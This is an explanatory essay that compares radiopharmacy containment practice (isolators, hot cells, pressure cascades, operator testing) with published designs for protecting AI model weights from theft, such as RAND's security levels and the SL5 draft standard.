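# Sterile radiopharmacy containment as a design model for protecting AI model weights

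## What happens in a radiopharmacy, and what are model weights?

A radiopharmaceutical is a radioactive medicine that doctors use to make images of organs or treat disease. A radiopharmacy prepares these medicines behind lead and in filtered air, then sends them out as measured doses for particular patients. Model weights are the learned numbers that hold an artificial intelligence (AI) model's abilities. They are stored in a computer file, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model. Developers of the most capable models try to protect these files from theft, and the people who design that protection have begun to specify isolated rooms, sealed networks and tightly limited exits. Radiopharmacies have some similar features. The question is whether someone protecting weights could use the radiopharmacy as a template, and where it would mislead them.

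### From the generator to the patient

The most common starting material is technetium-99m, a radioactive isotope used in tens of millions of scans a year. Its half-life, the time it takes half of a radioactive substance to decay, is six hours, so a hospital cannot keep it in stock. Instead, the hospital keeps a generator, a lead cylinder around a column of resin that holds molybdenum-99, which has a half-life of about 66 hours and decays into technetium-99m. The two elements bind to the resin differently, as *Sentinel Lymph Node Detection in Breast Cancer* explains, so salt water running through the column carries off the technetium and leaves the molybdenum behind. Pharmacists call this step elution.

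Drawing technetium from a generator takes little equipment. In *First-in-human infection imaging with 89Zr-labelled leukocytes*, staff at a South African hospital wiped the rubber stoppers of two vials with alcohol and let them dry. They pushed a vial of saline onto one of the generator's two spikes and an airless vial in a lead shield onto the other. The vacuum in the shielded vial drew the saline through the generator's column. When the bubbling died down, the shielded vial held the technetium. Lantheus, a generator supplier, fits a filter with 0.22-micrometre pores after the column to stop bacteria, but nothing in the liquid kills microbes that get in later. Curium (2022), another supplier, includes no antimicrobial agent and tells users not to use the liquid after 12 hours.

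For most scans, staff mix the technetium into a kit, a vial of ingredients that bind it and carry it to a chosen organ. *Issues with the European Pharmacopoeia Quality Control Method for 99mTc-Labelled Macroaggregated Albumin* describes one such preparation. Staff first checked for stray molybdenum, which would irradiate the patient without improving the picture. USP's *Radiopharmaceuticals* (2020), a chapter of the American standards for medicines, sets a limit of 0.15 microcuries of molybdenum per millicurie of technetium at the time of injection, though it binds pharmacies only where a regulator adopts it. After the check, staff added 3,700 megabecquerels (100 millicuries) of technetium, in 8 millilitres of saline, to a vial of albumin particles. They tilted the vial for two minutes and left it to stand for twenty. A vial like this can serve several patients.

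Elution and mixing are both aseptic processing, which means assembling a sterile product from sterilised parts without letting microbes in. This is necessary because nobody sterilises the finished product in its final container. *Guideline on current good radiopharmacy practice (cGRPP)* (Gillings, Hjelstuen and colleagues, 2021) puts both steps in the cleanest grade of air. An isolator, a sealed, decontaminated cabinet that staff work in through gloves or remote tools, can provide that air. *Influence of Storage Temperature on Radiochemical Purity of 99mTc-Radiopharmaceuticals* describes technetium work in an isolator. Stronger sources need a hot cell, a shielded workstation for radioactive material. *Design and Construction of a Radiochemistry Laboratory and cGMP-Compliant Radiopharmacy Facility* (Asor, Metebi and colleagues, 2024) describes hot cells at Michigan State University with three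 inches of lead in the walls and mechanical arms for drawing the final dose. A hot cell is not always an isolator. According to USP, some have their own sterile airflow, while others block only radiation and need a separate clean-air device inside.

A worker then disinfects the vial's stopper, pierces it and draws a unit dose, a measured quantity for one patient, into a syringe. A dose calibrator measures the syringe's radioactivity, and staff correct the reading for the decay expected before the scheduled injection. The label gives the isotope, its chemical form and the radioactivity at a stated time. Under the European guideline from Gillings and colleagues, which covers non-commercial sites such as hospitals, a designated person reviews the preparation and laboratory records before authorising release. The syringe then travels to the clinic in a lead container called a pig, and a clinician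 injects the dose.

### Why the danger runs both ways

The medicine endangers its handlers because gamma rays pass through glass, plastic and skin. Handlers can also contaminate the medicine with the microbes they carry, and an injection takes whatever is in the syringe past most of the body's defences. USP calls avoiding contamination by touch the most important factor in keeping a product sterile. *ARRONAX Cyclotron* (Vidal, Bourdeau and colleagues, 2020) describes a hospital radiopharmacy in Nantes where staff wash their hands, take off their clothes and put on low-lint overalls, overshoes, hair covers, masks and gloves before they go in.

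These two kinds of protection conflict. A lead shield around a vial can make the stopper hard to reach with an alcohol wipe, and it disturbs the clean air flowing over the stopper. USP suggests holding the wipe in right-angled forceps. It also allows staff to work quickly, moving their hands in and out of the cleanest zone repeatedly, to limit their radiation exposure. They must normally disinfect whatever they carry into that zone, but they may leave an unshielded source unwiped if wiping it would expose them to too much radiation. High air pressure keeps microbes out, but low pressure is needed to keep radioactive vapour in. USP acknowledges that strict aseptic practice is often impossible with radioactive material and asks for a balance between the patient's safety and the worker's.

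Time, distance and shielding are the three basic ways to protect workers from radiation. Time is the simplest, since halving the minutes spent near a source halves the exposure.

Distance does more, because radiation from a small source spreads out over a sphere whose surface grows with the square of its radius. For a source of activity $A$ at distance $r$, the dose rate is

$$D = \frac{\Gamma A}{r^2}$$

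where $\Gamma$ is a constant for the isotope. The University of Michigan's *Technetium* (2016) puts the dose rate from one millicurie at 760 millirem per hour at one centimetre. Take a syringe holding 20 millicuries. At one centimetre the rate is 15,200 millirem per hour. At 30 centimetres, roughly the reach of a pair of tongs, it is 15,200 ÷ 30², or about 17. At one metre it is 15,200 ÷ 100², or about 1.5. In the other common unit, the one-centimetre figure is 152 millisieverts per hour, so unshielded fingers that close would pass in an hour the 150 millisieverts that Vidal and colleagues give as the annual ceiling for their workers' hands. (A syringe is not really a point, so the figure at one centimetre is rough.)

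The half-value layer of a shielding material, $h$, is the thickness that stops half of the radiation. A thickness $x$ lets through a fraction $2^{-x/h}$. For technetium-99m in lead, Curium gives $h$ as 0.023 centimetres and the University of Michigan gives 0.027, so two millimetres of lead stop more than 99 per cent of the radiation on either figure. More energetic rays need far more metal. Asor and colleagues have three-inch walls because they work mainly with fluorine-18, for which the half-value layer of lead is about four millimetres.

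### From training run to data centre

A set of weights starts out as more or less random numbers. During training, software runs the model on an enormous amount of data and, after each batch, adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the model's outputs. Training a frontier model, meaning one at or near the limit of current capability, takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. At intervals the software saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights, so that a hardware fault does not wipe out the whole run. The last checkpoints are nearly as good as the finished model, so a developer has several files worth stealing before the model is finished.

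Testers then evaluate a checkpoint by running it to find out what it can do and how it might do harm, and researchers may train it further or study its internals. If the developer decides to serve the model to users, operators load copies of the weights into the memory of many machines. Users send in text and get text back, while the weights stay on those machines. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND and the usual starting point on this subject, lists five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, internal use, public access over a network, and installation on the premises of a separate organisation. In the last setting, the file itself goes to the other organisation.

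Weights also move between a developer's own data centres, normally as encrypted traffic over a network. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the most heavily defended systems, proposes much stricter controls. Every system with direct access to the weights would sit inside a weight enclave, the innermost isolated part of a network, and each enclave would stay within a single facility. A physical limit would cap how much data can flow out. Any transfer above the cap would have to go on encrypted physical media, so somebody would carry the model between sites, much as a courier carries a dose in a lead pig. The draft acknowledges that this could make training across distant sites infeasible and lists the problem as an open question.

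A thief who gets the file skips most of the expense of making it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. It puts the cost of running a stolen model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The thief would also need the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, but might infer it from the weights. With both, the thief could run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND follow-up (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), adds that weights can reveal some of the inventions that went into them. Guarding particular copies of the weights achieves nothing once the developer has published them.

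RAND wrote in 2024 that frontier models were reaching terabytes in size, and expected them to grow. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. RAND considers this size an advantage for defenders because it makes theft easier to notice or block. That applies to theft over a network, but size helps less against someone who is already in the room, because a portable drive that holds two terabytes fits in a pocket.

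Still, weights suit this comparison better than most secrets because they are a discrete object that a developer can keep in a few places and put walls around. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast them with research know-how, which is spread across code, documents and people's heads and can leak in a conversation, so nothing like a hot cell could contain it.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND grades protection by the kind of attacker it should stop. It interviewed 32 experts, catalogued 38 ways of stealing weights, and estimated which kinds of attacker could use each. It based its security levels, SL1 to SL5, on those estimates. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

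| Level | Attacker the system should stop | One measure at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Basic access controls on sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Weights only on servers, never on staff devices |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level hacking organisations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
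| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for weights in production use |

A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its attackers, but at SL5, the highest level, someone could only "plausibly" claim that the system thwarts most of them. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and they describe the attacker as equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure.

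RAND's levels are based on pooled expert judgement, whereas a physicist can measure lead's half-value layer and calculate how much radiation another millimetre will stop. The experts disagreed badly about defence against the strongest attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder such attackers. RAND asks for more independent layers of security at each step (two at SL3, four at SL4, eight at SL5), but nobody can calculate how much the eighth layer reduces the chance of theft.

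### Three claims the comparison could make

Research on this subject found no published work that develops the whole comparison between radiopharmacies and weight security. Any comparison between the two that appears here without a named source is an inference. Shared vocabulary doesn't help either, because "clean room" also means rewriting software without seeing the original code, and letting companies analyse pooled data without sharing the raw records with one another.

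Someone who proposes to treat weights like a radioactive medicine might mean only that the layout carries over, with nested enclosures, few openings, and no direct contact with the contents. The mechanical arms of a hot cell and the copy-resistant software of SL3 do seem to share an idea, since both let a person work on something without being able to handle it directly. This claim depends little on physics, so it could also hold for a file.

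The proposal might instead be about testing and release. Under USP's rules, a worker must pass a media fill before preparing most sterile doses. This is a rehearsal with nutrient broth in place of the medicine, and the broth is then incubated for 14 days to show whether any microbe got in. At SL4, RAND asks for a loosely similar test, in which staff stage attempts at exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of data out of a protected system. Whether this kind of testing carries over depends partly on the opponent, because attackers, unlike bacteria, can study a test and look for a way around it.

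The most ambitious claim, that the physical guarantees also carry over to model weights, looks doubtful. Lead weakens gamma rays whether or not the staff are honest. Technetium decays on schedule even if the cupboard is left unlocked, and a radiation detector will pick up a misplaced syringe. A copy of the weights on a stolen drive works as well after a year as on the day of the theft, and it emits nothing that a detector at the door could pick up.

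## Which of the pharmacy's barriers have counterparts around model weights?

Two designs for protecting weights, both from 2026, are detailed enough to compare with a radiopharmacy barrier by barrier. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the first, the SL5 draft, for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose members include security engineers from AI developers and data-centre operators. Version 0.1, from March, covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, so a gap in it may just mean that the group has not addressed that barrier yet. The second, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, from August, is a design for buildings that only run finished models (inference).

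### Clean-air zones and weight enclaves

A radiopharmacy that makes sterile medicines to its own recipes, rather than from ready-made kits, needs an ante-room leading to a buffer room, where staff do the sterile work in a cabinet with a steady stream of filtered air. Each space has an ISO class, an international grade that limits the number of particles of half a micrometre or larger in a cubic metre of air while people are working. USP allows 3,520 in the cabinet (class 5), 352,000 in the buffer room (class 7) and 3,520,000, a thousand times the cabinet's limit, in the ante-room (class 8).

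Simpler jobs need fewer layers. Staff who only mix kits and draw doses may put the cabinet in an ordinary room with a marked boundary. A dose that a single patient will receive within an hour needs no cabinet.

Thiergart and colleagues also nest one space inside another. Their outer layer is an air-gapped network, which has no connection to any outside network. Inside it are the weight enclaves, for training, inference, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and study of the model's internals. Other research, including experiments that AI models design and run, stays in the outer network under looser rules. So here too the number of layers depends on the work. RAND divides its inference centre into strict partitions joined by one-way data links and protocols verified by mathematical proof.

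As a layout, this is a close match. But a clean room stays clean because fans keep flushing it, and a network has nothing like that. USP wants filtered air to replace the whole volume of a class 7 room at least 30 times an hour. If the air mixes evenly and nothing adds new particles, a starting concentration $C_0$ falls after $t$ hours to

$$C(t) = C_0 e^{-nt}$$

where $n$ is the number of air changes per hour. With $n = 30$, a burst of particles drops to a tenth of its size in ln 10 ÷ 30 hours, or about 4.6 minutes. (Real rooms mix less evenly, so some corners take longer.) A clean room thus recovers from a small lapse by itself, whereas an intruder in a network stays until somebody finds them. In IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report, researchers describe Chinese state-sponsored groups that remained undetected in critical American networks for months or even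 years.

Pharmacists can also count the particles and compare the result with the limit, but nobody has a comparable number for an enclave. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet settled whether an enclave should be a separate rack, room or building.

### Pass-throughs, vestibules and staging areas

A pass-through is a small chamber with two doors for moving items across a barrier. USP forbids having both doors open at once and lets a pharmacy enforce this with a mechanical lock or just a written procedure.

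For people, the SL5 draft has almost the same mechanism. The whole network sits in Red Zones, which are hardened areas with controlled entry. Every entrance and exit has a vestibule with interlocking doors, identity checks, and sensors that detect a second person slipping in behind the first. But while a pharmacy's interlocks keep two bodies of air from mixing, regardless of who is carrying the box, a Red Zone's interlocks separate people so that guards can identify each one. A written procedure would not work in a Red Zone, because an intruder would ignore it.

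Data from outside wait in a staging area, physically separate from the internal systems, until screening software clears them. People then review what the software flagged, or a sample of it. A strict two-door rule would also require the staging machine to disconnect from the outside before connecting to the inside, which the draft does not specify.

This pairing does not hold for cleaning. A technician disinfects the outside of a vial and leaves the contents alone, but malicious training text does its damage through its content, so software has to check all of the text. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available methods for doing this are not good enough against a sophisticated attacker.

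### Mechanical arms and software interfaces

USP relaxes its dress rules for operators who work through a hot cell's mechanical arms. If all the sterile work is remote and the cell stands in an ordinary room, the operator needs no gown, mask or hair cover. Anyone who reaches in to set out supplies must dress according to the risk of contamination. If the cell contains a separate clean-air device, staff use smoke to check whether dirtier air drifts into the clean area. If it does, they must gown fully every time they reach into the cell. Otherwise, non-sterile gloves and a low-particulate lab coat are enough for work outside the clean area.

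The equivalent for model weights is a narrow software interface. Researchers outside an enclave can send requests to a model inside and receive its answers. They can also send in code, but only after it has been tested and cryptographically signed. The signature lets a machine verify who approved the code and that nobody has changed it since. Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive coding inside an enclave, so nobody there can try out commands on a live model.

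In the pharmacy and around model weights, the barrier is meant to limit what an operator can do, so that safety depends less on the operator's care or honesty. But a mechanical arm can make only a few movements, while software commands can be combined in ways that nobody has listed. Someone could issue a series of permitted operations that together extract the weights. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say that current chips have no mechanism to prevent it. They suggest that chips could accept operations only in an approved sequence, or that programmers could merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that no combination leaks data. It is not yet known whether either remedy would work for everyday training and research.

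Researchers also have no equivalent of the pharmacist's lighter dress, because every terminal on the outer network must itself be in a Red Zone. A researcher in San Francisco could work on a model hundreds of miles away, but only from a hardened office, not from home.

### Gowning, vetting and the second person

Before entering the buffer area, staff wash and dress much as they do at the Nantes hospital. USP also bans cosmetics, jewellery, nail polish and artificial nails, and requires sterile gloves and at least 30 seconds of washing up to the elbows. On leaving, staff throw away everything but the gown, which they may wear again during the same shift. Anyone with a rash, sunburn or a recent tattoo must tell a supervisor, because damaged skin can shed more microbes.

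They must also prove that they can do all this. New staff press their gloved fingertips and thumbs onto plates of growth medium three times, and the plates must show no colonies after a week's incubation. They repeat the test every 12 months, along with the media fill. Anyone away from the work for more than six months has to requalify in everything.

The SL5 draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels by how close they get to the weights. Everyone fills in a private version of the SF-86, the questionnaire for American security clearances. At the top two levels, investigators also interview candidates and their referees. Staff are rescreened every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, close to the pharmacy's annual cycle. Only people at the highest level, the custodians, may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and at least two authorised people must be there at all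 times. Sensitive operations on the weights need approval from two people, including at least one custodian.

The match between the pharmacy's gowning and technique tests and the vetting of people with access to weights is the weakest of the pairings. A gown holds back skin flakes whether or not the technician is honest, and a growth plate shows within a week whether the technique worked. Vetting is an attempt to predict what someone will choose to do, and a well-prepared spy will look like any other applicant. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet people well enough for SL5 without government help, which is partly why they rely on a second person. Someone is always watching in a Red Zone, whereas the pharmacy's designated person watches the qualification tests.

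### Permitted materials and signed code

USP allows only the furniture, equipment and supplies needed for the work into the clean rooms. Shipping cartons, other uncoated cardboard, food and drink must stay out. Carts must have smooth surfaces and cleanable wheels, and staff must disinfect the whole cart, including the wheels, before moving it from the dirty side of the ante-room to the clean side.

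Weight enclaves apply the same kind of rule to software by running only programs on an approved list. Their accelerators, the specialised chips that run models, check the signature on all code before executing it. An accelerator must reject unsigned code even from an attacker who fully controls the computer around it.

The closest match is between disinfecting surfaces and checking signatures on code, and the signature check is more thorough. Disinfectant reduces the number of microbes on a surface, and a hurried worker can miss a patch. A signature check fails if a single bit of the code has changed. But it can't detect a flaw that the signer overlooked, so finding flaws depends mostly on testing the code before it is signed.

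Of these designs, the one in RAND's *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) is probably the closest to a pharmacy. It is meant to protect an AI data centre against a nation-state. Comer and Young listed the steps of the process, cut every step and feature they could do without, and wrote constraints for what was left. The resulting design has fixed software, no networking, few physical inputs, hardly any staff on site, and a service that users would have to accept as slow and intermittent. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre "has limited upside", and came to think of the building as a "factory".

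| Pharmacy barrier | Closest measure for weights | Match | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested clean-air zones | Weight enclaves inside an air-gapped network | Close in layout | No particle count, and no flushing after a lapse |
| Two-door pass-through | Vestibules for people, staging areas for data | Close for people, partial for data | Data have no outside to wipe |
| Mechanical arms | Narrow software interfaces | Close in purpose | Permitted commands can combine into a theft |
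| Gowning and operator tests | Vetting and the two-person rule | Weak | Vetting has to predict intentions |
| Permitted materials only | Signed code only | Very close | A signature proves approval, not safety |

### What does a radiopharmacy add to a room built against spies?

Thiergart and colleagues did not start from a blank page. They took most of their physical rules from Intelligence Community Directive 705, which governs the rooms where American officials handle the most sensitive intelligence. Such a room is a sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF. Its walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous shell, with soundproofing against eavesdroppers and no windows unless a safety code demands them. Guards must answer an alarm within five minutes if secrets lie in the open, or fifteen if they are locked away. The draft also bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones from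 Red Zones. (USP bans needless electronic devices from clean areas too, but because of contamination.)

SCIF designers also have to contain the faint radio signals that working computers give off, because a capable enemy can sometimes reconstruct data from them. For racks that process the most sensitive models, Thiergart and colleagues therefore specify metal enclosures that weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of $10^{10}$ in power. Reducing technetium's gamma rays by the same factor would take about 33 half-value layers of lead, or between 7.6 and 9 millimetres according to figures from Curium and the University of Michigan. This may be the most exact parallel in the comparison, since engineers can measure both kinds of shield, although the rack's shield protects information rather than people.

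For walls, alarms and entrances, the SCIF is the better model and a radiopharmacy adds nothing to it, because pharmacy rules are designed to control microbes and mistakes by tired staff, not to stop an intelligent opponent who eavesdrops, bribes people and plants devices, as SCIF rules are.

The pharmacy is more useful as a model for the work inside the facility. People cleared to work in a SCIF usually read the secret itself, whereas a hot cell keeps even its most trusted operator away from the material while products keep going out. An AI data centre resembles the hot cell because code and data constantly arrive and results constantly leave. However, Thiergart and colleagues reached a similar answer with their enclaves without using a pharmacy as a model.

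The pharmacy's competence testing may be the more useful practice to borrow. A security clearance is mainly a judgement about whether someone can be trusted with a secret, but a loyal custodian can still copy the wrong file or leave a port open. The draft's access agreements and background checks do not test for competence. USP requires each operator to demonstrate the physical skill every year in front of an observer. A developer could test custodians in the same way, and have them rehearse a transfer with dummy weights before they handle real ones.

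A government agency accredits an official SCIF, but under the draft, a private company's own chief security officer or site security manager would certify the building. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

### Bringing auditors to the weights

Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish earlier proposed using SCIFs for a narrower purpose, audits by outsiders. In January 2024 a large model leaked from the French developer Mistral, reportedly through an employee of a company with which Mistral had shared it. The researchers argued that giving auditors the weights would lead to more such leaks. But if developers responded by only letting auditors query a model over a network, the audits would be shallow, because much of the work on a model's internals requires the weights.

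One proposal is to bring auditors to the weights. Auditors would give up their phones at the door of a SCIF, work freely inside, and take no paper or drives in or out. A milder version would give them stripped-down laptops with no ports, connected to the developer's own research system. Either way, information could leave only as fast as a person could copy it using a screen and keyboard. At ten one-byte characters a second, a very fast typist would need more than 6,000 years to copy the two terabytes of a trillion-weight model.

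A pharmacy sends the dose out to the patient, whereas a reading room brings the auditor to the weights. The room is closer to the hot cell, with the auditor as a visiting operator. Volkov and colleagues did not estimate the cost of the idea. They wondered whether working in a SCIF would cut an auditor's productivity by 20 per cent, by half or by a factor of ten, and left the question for later. They also acknowledged that the leaks behind the proposal did not come from audits. Mistral had shared its model with business partners who were developing applications, and those partners might not have agreed to work in a locked room.

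Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has since given outside evaluators, including METR, SecureBio and Accenture, "employee-like access" to its models, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, wants legislation to include such evaluators. Under this arrangement, an auditor's access relies on the protections that already apply to staff, so it is only as safe as those protections.

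### What developers have built

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how well they protect their weights. Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, guessed that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3. More than a year later, Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, put most of them at the end of SL2 or approaching SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. She added that some researchers still had weights on their laptops, which RAND's SL2 rules out. Both speakers know the industry firsthand (Ladish used to work on Anthropic's security team), but their estimates are informal and no company had confirmed them.

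Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which the company publishes and updates with some details removed to avoid helping attackers, gives a more direct account of 2026. In April the company began two ambitious security projects, one of them on extreme isolation. In May it postponed the deadline to September and said early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype of how its main research systems would look behind an air gap. Its engineers ran real workloads on the prototype to see how much productivity they would lose, but did not put as much effort into physical security.

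The project therefore simulated an enclave's working conditions and was not itself a working enclave. Anthropic says it has begun to put controls from the project into production and plans to move some inference into isolated environments soon. Its other project checks that a model's output came from a particular set of weights. For this, the company now signs all text passed between its internal systems, and the signing has already caught one rare, harmless fault. Anthropic also has a longer list of security improvements and aims to complete a strong majority of them by July 2027.

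On 30 November, Anthropic delayed the start of its next frontier model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026), the delay of at least six weeks is meant to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. Six weeks is enough time to fix software and make staff changes, but hardly enough to construct a building.

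Much of the SL5 draft has therefore not been implemented. No developer appears to have a complete air-gapped network with weight enclaves and a physical limit on outgoing data. Developers also cannot buy all the hardware they would need. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host computer's processor for part of their protection, and that commercial chip-makers do not promise that their chips will withstand physical attack. Designing new security features into a chip takes years. Senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft but, according to its acknowledgements, do not necessarily endorse all of it.

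RAND is more optimistic about buildings for inference alone. Two years after judging SL5 out of reach, it said developers could now build its proposed inference centre with proven technologies. Its view probably changed because the new design leaves out training and research, which constantly need new code. A building that runs one finished model can have fixed software, much as a hot cell can have fixed equipment for one medicine. RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so this centre has not been built yet either.

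Official standards are also at an early stage. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, included talks on the SL5 draft and on a RAND standard for SL3 in a July workshop. The same month, it published a first draft of its own threat analysis, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that the most widely used security standards were not designed for AI training. A developer could therefore comply with all of them and still lack most of the barriers described here.

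Thiergart and colleagues set a target of 2028 or 2029 and wrote mainly for a developer whose AI systems are close to doing AI research on their own. Those dates may be too late for Anthropic, which considers it plausible that its systems could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its safety goals by then, but the deadline for its main list of security improvements is not until July.

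### What isolation costs

The biggest drawback is probably slower research. AI researchers try something, look at the result and try again, often many times an hour. Inside a weight enclave, each new piece of code would have to be tested and signed before it could run. Anthropic built its prototype largely to measure this slowdown, but its October update gives no figure. Ladish guessed in 2024 that SL5 would take about a third of a developer's total budget, but stressed that he was not confident in the number. A company that took on this expense alone would be at a disadvantage against its rivals.

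Staffing rules would also be burdensome. Thiergart argued in her 2025 talk that government clearances take too long for the industry, and that many of its technical staff are not American citizens and cannot be replaced. She thought dividing knowledge into compartments, as intelligence agencies do, would slow the work prohibitively. She also thought persuading engineers to move to remote data centres would be extremely hard, which is one reason to allow hardened offices in cities. On the related problem of protecting research know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn of burdens on remote work, travel and communication, and say that some measures might need government support and years of preparation.

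RAND accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted access make its inference centre unsuitable for general use. The design would not suit a chatbot with millions of users, and RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

Training across several sites may be the hardest problem. Developers spread large training runs over more than one data centre when a single site cannot supply enough chips or power. The sites must keep exchanging gradients, the calculated adjustments to the weights, to keep training the same model. Thiergart and colleagues forbid any direct network connection between enclaves, so large transfers would have to go by courier. They suggest, speculatively, that sites might exchange gradients this way once a day. If a training step takes ten seconds and the sites would normally exchange gradients after every step, a courier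 would reduce 8,640 exchanges a day to one. The developer would have to find a training method that tolerates such infrequent exchanges or put the whole run in one building. Thiergart and colleagues are asking for evidence on whether two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, could make a long-distance link safe enough to avoid that choice.

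## Should a barrier keep things in or keep things out?

Every barrier compared so far has openings, because people, supplies and products must pass through it. In a pharmacy, air leaks through these openings from higher pressure to lower. If the pressure is higher around the medicine, clean air flows outward and keeps microbes away, but it also carries out any radioactive vapour. If the pressure is lower there, the vapour stays in, but air from the next room carries microbes towards the medicine.

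Model weights pose a similar problem. They need confidentiality and integrity, which mean that no one can take them or alter them without permission. A developer who guards only against theft may still let in something that corrupts the model.

### Air pressure, room by room

USP allows both kinds of pressure in one building. It relies on a pressure cascade, a series of rooms at stepped air pressures, so that air leaks only in the chosen direction. The buffer room must be at a higher pressure than the ante-room, and the ante-room must be at a higher pressure than the rest of the restricted area, where radiation rules limit who may enter. Each step must be at least 0.02 inches of water (about 5 pascals, or a twenty-thousandth of atmospheric pressure).

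Another rule applies if the pharmacy handles volatile or airborne products, such as iodine-131 or xenon. The restricted area must then be at a lower pressure than the unrestricted parts of the building. USP gives no figure for this step and refers pharmacies to their radioactive-materials licence, whose conditions can also override its other pressure rules. If a licence asked for 5 pascals here too, the pressures would be:

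| Space | Pressure relative to the public corridor | Where its air leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer room | +5 pascals | Into the ante-room |
| Ante-room | 0 | Into the restricted area |
| Rest of the restricted area | −5 pascals | Nowhere, so fans must extract it |
| Public corridor | 0 | Into the restricted area |

Air from the buffer room and the corridor ends up in the restricted area. A microbe from the corridor would have to move against the airflow at two doors to reach the medicine, while vapour from the buffer room would have to do so at one door to reach the public. The arrangement protects staff least, because escaping vapour passes through the ante-room where they dress.

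Five pascals sounds trivial, but it moves air quickly. Ignoring friction, a pressure difference $\Delta p$ drives air of density $\rho$ through a gap at

$$v = \sqrt{\frac{2\,\Delta p}{\rho}}$$

With a pressure difference $\Delta p$ of 5 pascals and an air density $\rho$ of 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre, the air flows at 2.9 metres per second, about twice walking pace. An open door lets the two pressures even out, which removes the protection. USP therefore requires gauges that monitor the pressure differences continuously. Staff must review the readings on every day of use and test the gauges every six months.

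The conflict also arises inside a single vial. USP notes that staff keep containers at neutral or negative pressure because a pressurised vial can spray radioactive liquid when a needle goes in. A vial at negative pressure draws in air instead, which does little harm in a clean-air cabinet because the air there has already been filtered. Low pressure around a sterile product is therefore acceptable as long as whatever flows in is clean.

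### Pressure sinks and pressure peaks

European rules for manufacturers apply the same reasoning to whole rooms. Under the European Commission's *Manufacture of Radiopharmaceuticals* (2008), pressure may have to be lower where the product is exposed, but the manufacturer must then protect the product another way, such as with airlocks that act as pressure sinks.

A pressure sink is a space at a lower pressure than the rooms on either side. Air flows in from both rooms and a fan extracts it, so air from one room never reaches the other. A pressure peak is a space at a higher pressure than both rooms. A fan supplies it with clean air, which flows out into both rooms and keeps their air from entering. If the pressure in the middle space were between the pressures of the two rooms, air would flow through it from one room to the other.

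*GMP Meets Radiation Protection* (Nuhn, 2026) describes current practice, in which the medicine sits in a hot cell at negative pressure. A clean room at the highest pressure in the building surrounds the cell, and ordinary spaces at negative pressure surround the clean room to catch contaminated air after an accident. This layout breaks the usual rule that the cleanest space has the highest pressure, so Nuhn advises manufacturers to talk to regulators before they finish detailed planning. Makers of highly toxic drugs and some hazardous biological products also use zones with higher or lower pressure than the spaces around them.

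Both devices add a third space between two rooms. This space can stop the flow in both directions, whereas a single opening can stop it in only one, but it requires running more fans and filters.

### Two sets of rules for computers

Computer scientists faced this conflict in the 1970s. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote rules for military computers that held files at several levels of secrecy, and Kenneth Biba wrote rules for protecting files from corruption. Sandhu's *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (1993) reviews both.

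The Bell–LaPadula rules protect confidentiality. A program may not read up, or open files more secret than its own level. It also may not write down, or write to files less secret than its own level, because it could copy secrets into a file that anyone can open. Information can therefore move only upwards. But a low-level program may write into a high-level file, so the rules allow tampering that would ruin a set of weights.

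The Biba rules protect integrity, so a high level means trustworthy rather than secret. A program may not read from a lower level, because bad data could cause errors, or write to a higher one, because it could corrupt something more trustworthy than itself. Information can therefore move only from higher levels to lower ones.

Suppose a computer has two levels, high and low, and its owner applies both sets of rules to the same labels.

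| Program's level | Bell–LaPadula allows | Biba allows | Both together allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Read high and low, write high | Read high, write high and low | Read high, write high |
| Low | Read low, write low and high | Read low and high, write low | Read low, write low |

Nothing can cross between the levels. In symbols, let $c$ stand for how secret something is and $i$ for how trustworthy it is. Information may flow from $x$ to $y$ only if

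$$c(x) \le c(y) \quad \text{and} \quad i(x) \ge i(y)$$

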